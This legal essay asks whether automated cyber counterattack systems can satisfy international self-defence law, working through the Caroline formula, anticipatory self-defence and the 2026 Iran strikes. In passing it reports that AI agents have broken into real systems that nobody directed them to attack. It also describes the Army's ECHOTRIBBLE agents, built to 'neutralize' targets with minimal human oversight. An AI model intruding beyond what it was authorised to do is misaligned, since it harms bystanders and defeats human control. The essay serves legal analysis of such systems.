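# Can automated response systems lawfully judge imminence and necessity at machine speed?

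## Automated response and the law of self-defence

International law forbids states to use force against one another, with few exceptions. The main exception is self-defence, which allows a state to use force to stop a use of force against it that is grave enough in its scale and effects to count as an armed attack. On a wider view, a state may also use force against an imminent attack. In both cases the force must be necessary, meaning that no reasonably available means short of force would stop the attack, and proportionate, meaning no greater than stopping the attack requires. Governments and lawyers developed these rules for ministers and generals, who usually had at least some hours to examine the evidence.

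An automated response system detects a hostile act and responds without a person approving that particular response. Examples include a naval gun that fires on an incoming missile by itself and software that cuts an infected computer off from its network. Many of these systems run at machine speed, too fast for a person to review a decision before it takes effect. The legal difficulty starts with counterattacks, which reach outside the defender's own systems to disrupt or damage the attacker's. When a machine launches one within milliseconds, either the machine has applied the tests of imminence, necessity and proportionality, or people applied them beforehand, when they could not know what the attack would look like. It is not obvious that either can satisfy the law.

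### From blocking traffic to using physical force

A state whose networks come under attack has a wide choice of responses. From the mildest up, they are roughly these:

1. Block traffic: refuse messages from a suspicious address.
2. Isolate a machine, or a whole segment of the network, so that an intruder who is already inside can get no further.
3. Enter the attacker's server to look around, or to copy what is on it.
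4. Disable that server, for a time or for good, so that it can no longer send commands.
5. Destroy data or equipment, by wiping disks or by sending commands that make machinery damage itself.
6. Use physical force, such as a missile aimed at the building that houses the attackers.

Blocking and isolating happen inside the defender's own network. Everything further down the list happens on someone else's computers or territory, usually abroad. Disabling a foreign server is a counterattack, but looking around it is not yet one, because looking disrupts nothing.

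Nearly all the automation in everyday use belongs to the two mildest kinds. Tanel Tammet, a computer scientist, surveyed it in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), published by NATO's cyber defence centre. Banks and similar organisations run software that automatically blacklists suspicious outside machines. The armed forces of several countries were by then researching, and beginning to deploy, systems that isolate a breached computer and move its work to a backup. Tammet notes that such systems typically don't launch counterattacks. He also quotes the design goals that the US National Security Agency (NSA) set for what it calls active cyber defence, which include "dialable levels of automated decision-making", meaning that the owner sets in advance how much the software may do on its own.

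An automated response confined to the defender's own systems can still do harm. Tammet expects that automatic defences will sometimes shut down critical systems by mistake, and thinks armed forces need a way to override them. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (2026), Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani use the electricity grid as their test case, because a grid operator may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent cascading failures. Neighbouring grids share the load, so isolating a substation in one country can disturb supply in the next without warning.

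For this reason, operators limit what grid automation can do on its own. According to Yazdinejad and colleagues, software can currently act on the network automatically, such as by cutting off a segment or rerouting control traffic, but it needs a person's authorisation to alter the logic of protective relays or throw physical switches. The same paper distinguishes rule-based automation, which is already common, from systems that choose among several responses according to context. Fully independent systems of the second kind remain largely conceptual in critical infrastructure.

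The list above therefore ranks responses by how far they reach and how forcible they are, the two things that matter most in the law of self-defence. The ranking is a poor guide to damage, because isolating a substation can cut power to a town, while copying a file from a foreign server may harm nobody.

### Systems in service and systems on paper

Guns are the oldest automatic response systems in military service. US Navy ships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, since 1980. In automatic mode, it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires without a further order, because a missile skimming the waves may come into view only seconds before it hits. Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, calculates where incoming rockets will land and launches interceptors at those heading for populated or protected areas. Its crews can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically.

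Few people regard either weapon as a problem for the law on when states may use force, because both destroy an object that is already in flight towards the defender. The crew does not need to know who fired it, and nobody at the launching site is harmed. A mistaken shot at empty air wastes little more than the ammunition, though a mistaken shot at an airliner would be far more serious. A counterattack through a network has none of these advantages, because it must be directed at a particular target, and that target must be identified correctly.

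The landmark for software was the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, called the first automated network defence tournament. In the final, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, machines competed for eleven hours with no human help. Each had to find flaws in a set of programs, repair its own copies and prove that it could exploit the same flaws in its rivals' copies. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks cites a description of the winner, built by the company ForAllSecure, as able to heal a friendly system while scanning and attacking weaknesses in an adversary's. In 2017 a Pentagon innovation office contracted for a project named Voltron, to find, patch and exploit software flaws automatically. The contract outlined defensive uses, but the same tool could also be used for offensive hacking.

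The contest proved that one machine could defend and attack at the same time. It did not test whether a machine can tell when it ought to attack, because every computer belonged to the game, every opponent had agreed to play, and no hospital depended on any of the programs. A decade later, there is little doubt about the technical ability, since AI agents have broken into real computer systems that nobody told them to attack.

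The best-known claim that a government meant to automate the counterattack itself predates the contest and is much harder to check. In August 2014, *Wired* published an account by the journalist James Bamford, who had interviewed the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden in Moscow. Snowden described an NSA program code-named MonsterMind, whose software would watch internet traffic for signs that a foreign cyberattack was starting and could then counterattack without human involvement. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, a wire story, notes that the *Wired* article described the program as "in the works". Snowden worried that the software would hit the wrong target. Attackers often route their traffic through other countries, so a person in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, and the automatic response might then strike a Russian hospital.

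Nobody has since proved in public that the program existed, and the NSA declined to discuss specifics. The wire story rests on the interviews, while the news agency report that SecurityWeek carried credits a leaked document and adds that *Wired* had reviewed some of the leaked papers. Deeks writes cautiously that the agency reportedly developed such a system, or at least sought to. The account included automatic blocking, which would be unremarkable, and an automatic counterattack, which matters legally but remains an allegation.

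ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army programme that became widely known in October 2026, is much better documented. Biddle (2026) reported on it for The Intercept in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, using documents that Army Cyber Command had circulated to possible contractors. The command wants AI agents, programs that pursue a set task on their own, to move through computer networks and "neutralize" targets in them. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) separated what anyone can check from what only The Intercept had seen, in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*.

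The public details come from the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, which runs the effort with the command's technology centre. According to its event page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on systems with no connection to any outside network. Slides from a briefing on 24 June show the software reaching a laptop, finding nearby devices and copying itself in versions suited to an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. Companies submitted 65 white papers, five of which were presented to an assessment team, and the organisers picked one bid on 8 October without naming the firm. The slides scheduled a prototype for about 23 November, some six months after the start of work. That date looks optimistic because, as Stanciuc found, no contract was yet in place in October.

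In a leaked question-and-answer document for vendors, which Biddle quotes, the Army describes ECHOTRIBBLE as "primarily focused" on offensive missions and explains that neutralising could mean "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target". Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's article, reports that the Army would be able to give the agents "predefined triggers" that determine what they attack and where. According to the same summary, the security executive Hyrum Anderson worries that if an adversary had set up its controls inside an American water utility, an agent on its way to the target might take down the utility as well.

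None of this makes ECHOTRIBBLE a self-defence system. Nothing made public describes it as waiting for an attack and then striking back, and an offensive tool can sit unused until a commander orders a particular mission. But its software travels through foreign systems, disables what it finds and works from conditions that people set in advance, and an automatic counterattack would need all three capabilities. Whether ECHOTRIBBLE becomes an automatic counterattack system depends on who sets the triggers and on what evidence.

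The Army says it still keeps people involved. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, told a conference in the same month that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person supervises the agents. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a board inside the command decides, task by task, which agents may work unsupervised. This does not contradict the ECHOTRIBBLE requirement, which concerns a tool not yet built, but it suggests that the current arrangement is provisional.

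The U.S. Army is also looking to automate cyber defence. On 27 April 2026 it brought 14 senior security executives to the Pentagon to speed up the use of AI agents in defending networks, according to the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. Officials stressed that the exercise concerned securing the Army's own networks, not offensive use, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), although participants also discussed luring and manipulating an adversary's AI agents and how such deception might work alongside automated defences. Under a separate effort, Project Griffin, the Army planned to ask companies for tools for "agentically responding to cyber threats", according to AFCEA, a military communications association. That phrase would cover anything from blocking an address to disabling a foreign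 server.

### The Charter rules

The law on when a state may resort to force is called *jus ad bellum*. It is separate from the law on how states may fight once a war has begun, which covers matters such as the protection of civilians. Most of the *jus ad bellum* is based on two provisions of the United Nations Charter of 1945.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits member states from threatening or using force against other states. The Security Council can authorise force, and a state can consent to foreign forces acting on its territory. Otherwise, the relevant exception is Article 51, which preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that uses this right must immediately report its actions to the Council. The requirements of necessity and proportionality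 come from customary law rather than the text of Article 51. Customary law consists of rules that bind states because states have long followed them as law.

Both articles are older than computer networks, but most states accept that the Charter and the right of self-defence apply to what they do through them. A few, Cuba among them, have resisted the idea. No treaty expressly forbids autonomous cyber tools. Deeks concludes that a state could lawfully rely on algorithms to defend itself against armed attacks through networks, even in a way that looks like automatic self-defence, provided the algorithms act consistently with necessity and proportionality. The legality of a response thus depends on the same questions whether a general or a program sets it off. In order, they are:

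1. **Is there an armed attack, or an imminent one?** Most hostile acts in networks, including nearly all spying, are not grave enough to count. If the attack has not begun, everything turns on how close it must be, and here lawyers still start from the *Caroline* formula of the 1840s, which requires a danger so pressing that it leaves no moment for deliberation.
2. **Whose is it?** Attribution means establishing who carried out an act and whether a state is legally responsible for it. A computer's address shows where a message last came from, which may be a long way from the person who sent it.
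3. **Is force necessary?** If closing a connection would stop the attack, the state may not use force instead.
4. **Is this force proportionate?** The measure is what it takes to stop the attack. The law of armed conflict has a rule of the same name, about harm to civilians, and the two are easy to confuse.
5. **Has the state reported it to the Security Council?** The report comes afterwards, so speed is no obstacle to it. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a missing report may count as evidence that a state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence. To write an honest one, officials need a record of what the machine detected and why it responded as it did.

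A state that cannot answer yes to each of the first four has no right to use force in self-defence, though it may still have lawful responses short of force. Deeks thinks that building a system able to work through these questions is "easier said than done". Governments have indicated that they would weigh the attacker's apparent intent and identity before calling something an armed attack or a use of force, and in 2021 she judged it virtually impossible for an autonomous system to assess such factors before responding. AI has improved a lot since then, and a current model may well analyse hostile code faster and better than a human analyst. But skill was only part of the difficulty. Evidence of what a foreign government intends often lies outside the network, in its diplomacy or troop movements, and a system that monitors traffic on a power grid has no access to it.

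Robert Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense whom Deeks cites, was willing to accept that the United States might need automatic counterattack, but warned that it could inadvertently bring down an aeroplane. He proposed involving scientists, lawyers and ethicists, building in automatic safeties and keeping people overseeing the systems. Much of that work has to happen before any attack. It amounts to pre-authorisation, in which people decide in advance the conditions under which a system may respond.

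### Three states and a power grid

Suppose three states, A, B and C, are at peace with one another. Code hidden in the controls of A's power grid starts exchanging messages with a server in C. A's analysts link that server to B. Damage to the grid could follow in under a second, before anyone in A's control room has read the first alert.

A's automated response system has three options. It can isolate the substation where the code sits, which affects only A's own network but may interrupt the local power supply. It can disable the server in C, which ends the exchange of messages but is a counterattack on a machine in a country that may know nothing about the operation. Or it can damage B's control network, which analysts believe B uses to direct the operation.

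Several things are unknown at that moment. The messages may carry an order to wreck equipment, or they may be routine check-ins from a spying tool that will never wreck anything. B may run the server, or someone else may have chosen it because A would blame B. The grid may contain other copies of the code that isolating one substation would not affect. No person in A has approved any of the three responses to this event, although officials may have decided months ago under what conditions the system could use each one.

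## What the Caroline correspondence requires

The *Caroline* formula comes from an 1841 letter in which Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, complained about a British raid on a small steamboat of that name. He wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The phrase "no moment for deliberation" could almost describe a cyberattack that ends before anyone reads the alert. Whether it helps a state that lets a machine respond depends on what Webster was asking Britain to prove.

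### The raid and the letters

In December 1837 Britain was putting down a rebellion in Upper Canada, now part of Ontario. Some of the rebels fled to New York State, gathered American recruits and occupied Navy Island, on the British side of the Niagara River. Lord Ashburton, later Britain's special envoy to Washington, described what followed in a letter printed alongside Webster's in *The Diplomatic and Official Papers of Daniel Webster, While Secretary of State* (1848). By 29 December several hundred men with twelve guns held the island and were firing on the Canadian shore, and the *Caroline*, a privately owned American boat, was bringing them men and arms. That night a British party set out to capture the boat at the island. They found it moored on the American shore instead and attacked it there, and at least one American died. The party set the boat alight and sent it over Niagara Falls.

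Tensions had eased by 1840, when New York arrested a Canadian, Alexander McLeod, for murder and arson. He had boasted of joining the raid and killing an American, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *People v. Alexander McLeod, 1841*. Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, demanded his release, arguing that the raid was an act of state for which no individual could be held responsible in court. Webster accepted that principle in his reply of 24 April 1841, but New York still tried McLeod, and a jury acquitted him. Webster also denied that the raid itself was lawful, and the famous words come from that part of his letter.

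Webster set a strict standard because the British had used force inside a country at peace with them, where "nothing less than a clear and absolute necessity" would justify it. He also put the burden of proof on Britain, which had to show that warning the people on board was impracticable or useless, that the raiders could not wait for daylight, that they could not separate the innocent from the guilty, and that seizing the Caroline would not have been enough.

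Ashburton answered on 28 July 1842 that the two governments agreed on the law and differed only on the facts. He compared Britain to a man whose attacker stands on ground where the man has no right to follow, but holds a weapon long enough to reach him, and asked how long the man must wait for the authorities. He added that an American militia regiment had watched the firing from a nearby island without interfering. To argue that there had been "no moment for deliberation", he said that the commanding officer learned only on rounding Navy Island that the boat lay on the American side. Ashburton regretted that Britain had not apologised at once. On 6 August Webster let the matter drop without conceding the facts, so the two governments never agreed on whether the attack met the test they had both accepted.

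### The formula, clause by clause

"Instant" concerns time and is the closest of the conditions to something an instrument can measure. A ship's radar can calculate from a missile's speed and course how many seconds remain. Equipment on a power grid can record just as precisely when a message arrived, but what happens next depends on what the sender intends, which the equipment can't measure.

Green (2006) points out in *Docking the Caroline* that the word can also refer to either the time before an expected attack or the time between an attack and the response. In his view, the *need* to respond must be immediate, but the response may take longer. Britain took 23 days to respond to Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, and the coalition began its campaign to expel Iraq from Kuwait five months after the invasion. Other states generally accepted both delays, partly because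 the occupations were continuing and the need to respond therefore remained. Responding quickly does not by itself help a state satisfy the formula.

"Overwhelming" concerns how grave the need is. Some lawyers have taken it to mean a threat to the state's survival, but Green thinks state practice rules this out, since the loss of the Falklands hardly threatened the survival of the United Kingdom. He would instead require a reasonable need, weighed against the general ban on force. Instruments can measure how many megawatts a grid has lost and detect which hospitals have lost power, but people have to decide how much those harms should count against the rights of another state. They might do so in advance by setting a threshold.

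The "no choice of means" clause is difficult to apply because it depends on whether a milder measure would have stopped the danger. A program can estimate the result of a measure nobody tried, but no sensor can observe it. Green reads the clause as "no *reasonable* choice of means", so that a state need not try every peaceful step when the steps would plainly fail. Webster allowed for this when he accepted that a warning might have been "unavailing".

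In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, Roscini (2026) doubts that anyone can turn "reasonable", as applied to self-defence, into computer code, because the idea is so abstract and context-dependent. He relies partly on a 2019 Red Cross report's claim that AI systems cannot understand concepts or reason abstractly, which describes current models badly. A more durable objection is that some of the evidence lies outside the network, such as whether a minister abroad would have switched off the offending server if asked.

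Webster required the response itself to involve "nothing unreasonable or excessive" and to be "limited by that necessity, and kept clearly within it". An automated system can check whether a server it has attacked still replies, but it may detect very little of what else failed at the same time. Webster's harshest complaint was that the raiders burned the boat without caring who might still be aboard, and a state that disables a foreign server without finding out who depends on it is open to the same complaint. Even with full information, someone must still compare the harm with the need. Webster's letter gives little guidance on how to do this, so the modern test of proportionality has to supply the rest.

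In the example of the three states, the server in C is in much the same position as the *Caroline*, since it is in a third country and carries something the attackers need. To justify disabling it, A must therefore show Webster's "clear and absolute necessity". A doesn't need to show this to isolate a substation, because it would be acting only on its own equipment.

The remaining requirement is that there be "no moment for deliberation". A system may be able to estimate the time left before the damage occurs, but whether that is enough time to deliberate depends on who is deliberating and about what.

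### Whether the formula is still law

Much of the formula's prestige comes from the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, which cited it when rejecting the defence's argument that Germany invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing. The Tokyo tribunal accepted a similar claim on very different facts. It held that the Netherlands had lawfully declared war on Japan before Japan attacked, because the attack was demonstrably imminent. Green notes that the tribunal did not cite the *Caroline*.

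Green found that governments seldom invoke the *Caroline*, although Israel did so over its rescue of hostages at Entebbe in 1976 and Iraq did so in 1980 over its war with Iran. He also found that the International Court of Justice had never relied on Webster's formula when deciding a self-defence case. The Court's silence on it in the *Nicaragua* case of 1986 is a particular problem for the formula's supporters, because a treaty reservation obliged the Court to decide that case on customary law alone.

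The *Caroline* formula has odd origins for a rule between states. The ship was privately owned, the men on Navy Island acted for no government, and in 1837 states still claimed a vague and much wider right of "self-preservation". The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, concluded in 2001 that the incident really involved the plea of necessity, a separate excuse in the law of state responsibility. Occelli (2003), in *"Sinking" the Caroline*, went further and denied that the formula is customary law, partly because Ashburton may have accepted Webster's wording only as a diplomatic concession.

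Green accepts much of this history but thinks it is irrelevant to whether the rule binds states today. States always have political motives for their legal claims, and a rule that two states improvised can still bind all of them if the rest later adopt it. On his evidence, states adopted the requirement that self-defence be necessary and proportionate, and they apply it both to attacks under way and to future ones. They did not adopt Webster's exact terms, some of which are stricter than current practice. The formula also leaves out the Charter's requirements of an armed attack and a report to the Security Council. He concludes that the formula is useful as a guide to today's law but should not be used in place of it.

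A more radical objection is that Article 51, which allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", displaced the formula, at least for attacks that have not begun. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, Brazil, Pakistan and the Soviet Union argued that force against a mere threat is unlawful in itself. Ireland and China, among others, objected that the threat was not imminent, which would have been irrelevant if an imminent threat could never justify force.

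The United States takes the opposite view of Article 51. An Air Force legal manual cites the *Caroline* and treats the Charter's "inherent right" of self-defense as including force against an imminent attack. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*, a March 2026 post defending those strikes, quotes the manual and argues that the word "inherent" preserved earlier law under the Charter.

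It is far from clear that the earlier law included Webster's limits. In 1923 Italy bombed and occupied Corfu over a killing it blamed on Greece, and the council of ambassadors that handled the dispute held the occupation lawful. The Nuremberg judgment, which came after the Charter, is better evidence that the limits apply today. Roscini considers it still debated whether states have a right to act before an attack, but insists that if they do, they must interpret imminence as strictly as possible.

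The dispute over whether Article 51 displaced the Caroline formula makes only a limited difference for automated systems. If Article 51 did displace it, a system may not counterattack until an armed attack has begun, but the counterattack must still be necessary and proportionate.

### Deliberation at machine speed

Read literally, "no moment for deliberation" supports automation, because it makes force lawful when there is no time to deliberate. Nobody can deliberate in half a second, so an attack that fast meets that condition, and the state may use a machine because only a machine can act in time. Roscini is cautious about such systems but accepts the practical premise that a state facing a cyberattack may have to decide very quickly whether and how to react. Ashburton's officer also seems to fit this reading, since he came round the island, saw the boat and attacked.

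But the clause must require more than that people be too slow to respond. Otherwise, nearly every automated intrusion would satisfy it, including those that a firewall could stop, and a state could satisfy it by leaving nobody on watch. Ashburton's example is also less helpful than it looks, because the British had planned to capture the boat and only her position surprised the officer. Similarly, a state that installs a counterattack system has had months to think about most of what matters, including how likely it is that the attacker's server will be in a third country.

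Others read "no moment for deliberation" purely as a limit on when a state may use force, so the state must still judge whether such an occasion has arisen. This fits Webster's letter much better. He was describing an exception to the rule that states respect one another's territory, and he wrote that the extent of self-defence was "to be judged of by the circumstances of each particular case". A raider with literally no time to think could not have known that he had no choice of means, so the literal reading makes two parts of the formula conflict.

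Webster's letter does not establish that a person must do the judging, though Roscini argues that the present rules imply human judgement. Webster demanded a justification from the British government more than three years after the raid, and he did not specify who had to judge or when. A state might try to meet that demand by proving afterwards that the facts were as the formula requires, whether a person or a program had acted on them. Ashburton thought that when a state pleads necessity, the parties' intentions matter most. For an automated response, those would presumably be the intentions of the people who set the system up, the only ones a government could offer as its own.

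A stranger possibility is that the machine itself deliberates. If deliberating means comparing options by their likely results, a system that weighs isolating a substation against disabling a server has deliberated, even if it took a millisecond. There was then a moment for deliberation, so the state fails Webster's test and loses the right to defend itself by buying a faster computer, which can't be correct. One could reply that a machine's comparison isn't real deliberation, but it is hard to see why a country's right to defend itself should depend on a question in the philosophy of mind.

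The way out, I would suggest if one were drafting Webster's letter today, is to ask what the time was for.

Every alternative Webster lists takes time, whether warning the people on board, waiting for daylight, or seizing and holding the boat. Read alongside that list, "no moment for deliberation" means that no time remains for a milder measure to work. Roscini similarly explains imminence as a situation with no time to pursue alternatives to armed force. On this reading, whether time remains depends on how long the alternatives would take, regardless of how fast the decision-maker thinks. Neither Webster nor Ashburton stated this reading, but it fits the letter and avoids penalising a state for having fast computers.

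Speed often weakens the case for a counterattack, because a system that can isolate a substation within a millisecond gives the state a milder option that a human crew would not have had. In the grid example, A has no time to warn C's government by telephone, but it can isolate the substation. If that would prevent the damage, A has no right under the formula to disable the server in C, however little time its engineers had. If the server is about to trigger other copies of the code across the grid, A's case is much stronger. Much therefore depends on whether A's system can distinguish these two situations before the damage begins.

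## How far before an attack a state may act

Even if A's engineers could see the damage coming, they would still need to know how early the law lets A respond. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, whose scheme Middle East Eye summarised after Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, sorts views on this into three. The first, held by some governments, allows force only after an attack, so A would have to wait until equipment starts to fail. The second also allows force against an imminent attack, and some governments would let A act weeks early on good evidence that B has decided to attack. The third, held by a few people, allows force even against a threat expected in the future, so A could act because B may become dangerous one day. The second view needs dividing further, because its supporters disagree widely about what "imminent" means.

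### Waiting for the attack, or for its launch

On the narrowest view, which is a literal reading of Article 51, a state must wait until an armed attack has occurred. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of 120 mostly developing countries, declared in 2019 that the article is "restrictive" and that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret it. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), a survey of government statements on force in networks, reports that the African Union's 55 members lean towards the same view. In its common position, the Union calls anticipatory self-defence "controversial" and argues that peace is safer if states read the exceptions to the ban on force narrowly. The view also has a practical advantage, since a state would find it harder to invent a past attack than an expected one.

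The International Court of Justice's *Nicaragua* judgment gives this position less support than it appears to. Nicholas Tsagourias, in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law*, counts the Court among the position's supporters because of that judgment. But the Court said there that it was expressing no view on imminent attacks, since the parties had not raised the issue.

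Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar, kept to the text of Article 51 but argued that an attack starts once the attacker has committed itself in an apparently irrevocable way, even if nothing has been hit yet. He called a response at that stage "interceptive" self-defence. His best-known example is the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor. On his reasoning, the United States could lawfully have sunk the fleet at sea before the bombing began.

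Dinstein's view suits missile defence, because radar can detect a launch while there is still time to react. It suits networks badly, because an order from a server abroad arrives in a fraction of a second. The Tallinn Manual, a guide to international law in cyberspace sponsored by NATO's cyber defence centre, takes the view that this speed would usually leave no time to intercept anything.

The traditional reading of the *Caroline* formula lets a state act before the launch if the attack is close in time. Schmitt and Pakkam found that governments with published positions on cyber operations generally accept a right to act against an imminent attack. France, for instance, would respond to a cyberattack "that has not yet been triggered but is about to be", if the attack is certain and its likely effects are serious enough. France also rejects preventive force, and Brazil and Germany have issued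 similar cautions.

Michael Schmitt, the American professor who edited the Tallinn Manual, explains in Articles of War's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025) that lawyers insisted a state wait until just before an attack because this gives diplomacy the most time to work. But a state can seldom tell when an adversary will launch a cyberattack, and most of the Tallinn experts concluded that a test based on time would usually be unworkable for such attacks.

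### Several factors, or the last chance

In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed judging imminence by several factors together:

- the nature of the threat and how immediate it is
- how probable an attack is
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
- how much harm it would do if nobody stopped it
- whether the state is likely to get another chance to act effectively, with less harm to bystanders.

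The Obama administration used the same list in a December 2016 report, which *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* quotes. The Attorneys General of Britain and Australia, Jeremy Wright and George Brandis, endorsed the list in speeches the following year.

Bethlehem wrote his principles for attacks by terrorist groups. Wright also had terrorists in mind when he argued that states can no longer expect to see "troops massing on the horizon", as Scottish Legal News reported in *Attorney General to set out legal basis for strikes against terror targets*. His point holds equally for terrorist cells and hacking units, but much less for armies. Commercial satellite pictures showed Russian troops gathering around Ukraine for months before the 2022 invasion. The case for extending Bethlehem's list to cyberattacks by states is therefore better than the case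 for extending it to their conventional attacks.

The speech did not make the test easier to apply. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"* argued that Wright had conflated two very different interpretations of imminence and left the British position less clear. The list also assigns no weights to its factors. A cabinet can debate them until it reaches a decision, but a programmer has to set numbers that determine, for example, whether a 2% chance of a national blackout outranks a near-certain power cut in one town. Those numbers amount to a policy on how much risk of wrongly starting a war the country will accept.

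Schmitt's own test, published in 2003, does not require the attack to be close in time. A state may act in the "last window of opportunity", when the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim will lose its chance of an effective defence unless it acts. Most of the Tallinn experts adopted this test, and they illustrated it with a state that learns of a plan to blow up its main oil pipeline within two weeks by making the controllers raise the pressure. The state cannot protect the controllers because it does not know which software flaw the attackers will use, but it knows where and when the people involved will meet. The experts thought it could lawfully strike them there if lesser means would not be enough.

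Australia has defended this test more fully than any other government. Brandis said that a devastating cyberattack might take only a split second to launch, and asked whether anyone seriously believed that a state had no right to act before that moment. Australia repeated his words in the United Nations' 2021 collection of national positions. Schmitt and Pakkam presume that the United States agrees, but found that most governments with a published position have not chosen between the closeness-in-time test and the last-window test.

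The test also has less independent support than the number of citations suggests. Schmitt proposed it, edited the manual that adopted it and co-wrote the survey of how states received it. Most of the Tallinn experts agreed with him, but they were giving their own opinions, and only states can make customary law.

Kevin Jon Heller argued against the test in *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025). He counted at most four states that had ever relied on it (the United States, Britain, Australia and probably Israel), against the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement. The figure of 120 needs some care, because the Movement's statements condemn "pre-emptive attack" and any reinterpretation of Article 51 without mentioning last windows. Read literally, they would also rule out force against an attack five minutes away. But Heller needs only to show that states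 have not generally accepted the test, and four supporters are far too few for general acceptance.

Heller also objects that the test is too easy to stretch. In February 2022, Schmitt rejected Russia's excuse for invading Ukraine and wrote that a state may act only if its adversary has the capability to attack, has decided to attack, and is about to leave it no effective defence. In June 2025, when nobody claimed that Iran had a nuclear weapon, Schmitt wrote that, for a threat this grave, one could reasonably stretch capability to cover the likelihood of acquiring it in the near term. Heller asks whether the near term means a week, a month or a year, and how likely the acquisition must be. He fears that states will make honest mistakes about what others intend and, more often, will use the test as a pretext.

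Schmitt did not declare the Israeli operation lawful. He thought it failed the traditional test, which is based on timing, and that lawyers could reasonably argue either way under his own test. This may be a bigger problem for automation than Heller's criticism. If the person who devised the test cannot say whether it covers one of the most closely studied military operations of recent years, a programmer has little hope of turning it into a rule.

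Heller thinks there is a strong case that hypersonic weapons have made the narrowest view too restrictive, and he sympathises with Schmitt's complaint that it would be absurd to make a state "take the first hit". He does not defend the view as good policy, and replies only that many absurd rules are still law.

None of these positions extends to preventive force, which a state uses against a threat that may arise later, when the adversary does not yet have the means to attack or has not decided to. Schmitt and Heller agree that it is unlawful. Israel has come closest to making it a policy. Under what commentators call the Begin Doctrine, it claims a right to stop regional enemies from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor. The United States joined the condemnation, reasoning that nobody had shown that Iraq was planning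 an attack and that the mere capacity to destroy another state does not justify force against the state that has it.

### The Iran war as a test case

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. The United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) contains the official American justification. In it, Ambassador Michael Waltz wrote that any analysis of the threat's imminence must account for Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct". He cited the 1979 seizure of the American embassy, bombings, attacks on US troops in Iraq and Iran's support for Hamas. He added that the United States had exhausted peaceful measures. In a letter of June 2025, the United States had already asked the Security Council to consider the Iranian threat in light of "more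 than four decades" of conduct.

Past attacks and hostile slogans can be relevant, since Bethlehem's list includes a continuing pattern of armed activity. But much of the history Waltz cites is decades old. The more recent entries include over 100 attacks on Americans by Iran and groups it backs between 2021 and 2024, and a large expansion of Iran's missile production since June 2025. The attacks may help to show that Iran is dangerous, and the missile production may help to show that it was becoming more dangerous, but neither shows that Iran had decided on a new attack. The letter does not identify a particular attack that Iran was about to launch.

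Brian Finucane, who has helped draft letters of this kind for the US government, argues in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that any right of self-defence the United States gained from the hostage crisis expired long ago. One reason is that the two countries settled the crisis in the Algiers Accords. The United States did not invoke the crisis even when it fought Iran at sea in 1987 and 1988. He also cites the head of the US National Counterterrorism Center, who resigned on 17 March and wrote that Iran had "posed no imminent threat to our nation".

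Secretary of State Marco Rubio had offered a more specific argument on 2 March. He said the administration believed that Israel was about to attack Iran and that Iran would immediately retaliate against American forces, so the United States struck first to reduce the damage. DAWN (2026), a campaign group, says Pentagon briefers had told congressional staff the day before that Iran was not planning to strike American forces unless Israel attacked first. DAWN treats this as a contradiction, but Rubio's argument also assumed that Israel would attack first.

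Eliav Lieblich makes the better objection in *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (Just Security). Ordinary anticipatory self-defence already requires guessing what one adversary will do. Rubio's version requires two guesses, that Israel would attack and that Iran would then retaliate against the United States, and either government might have changed its mind. In Lieblich's example, Isabella threatens Ira, who warns that if she attacks he will shoot Usa. Usa may have some claim to stop Ira first if she is not involved in the quarrel, but if she is helping Isabella, she must stop helping before she can claim that shooting Ira is necessary. The United States had spent months planning the opening strike with Israel, so Lieblich concludes that Rubio's argument fails. President Trump contradicted Rubio's argument within hours, and Rubio later retracted it, as D'Alessandra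 (2026) records in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*.

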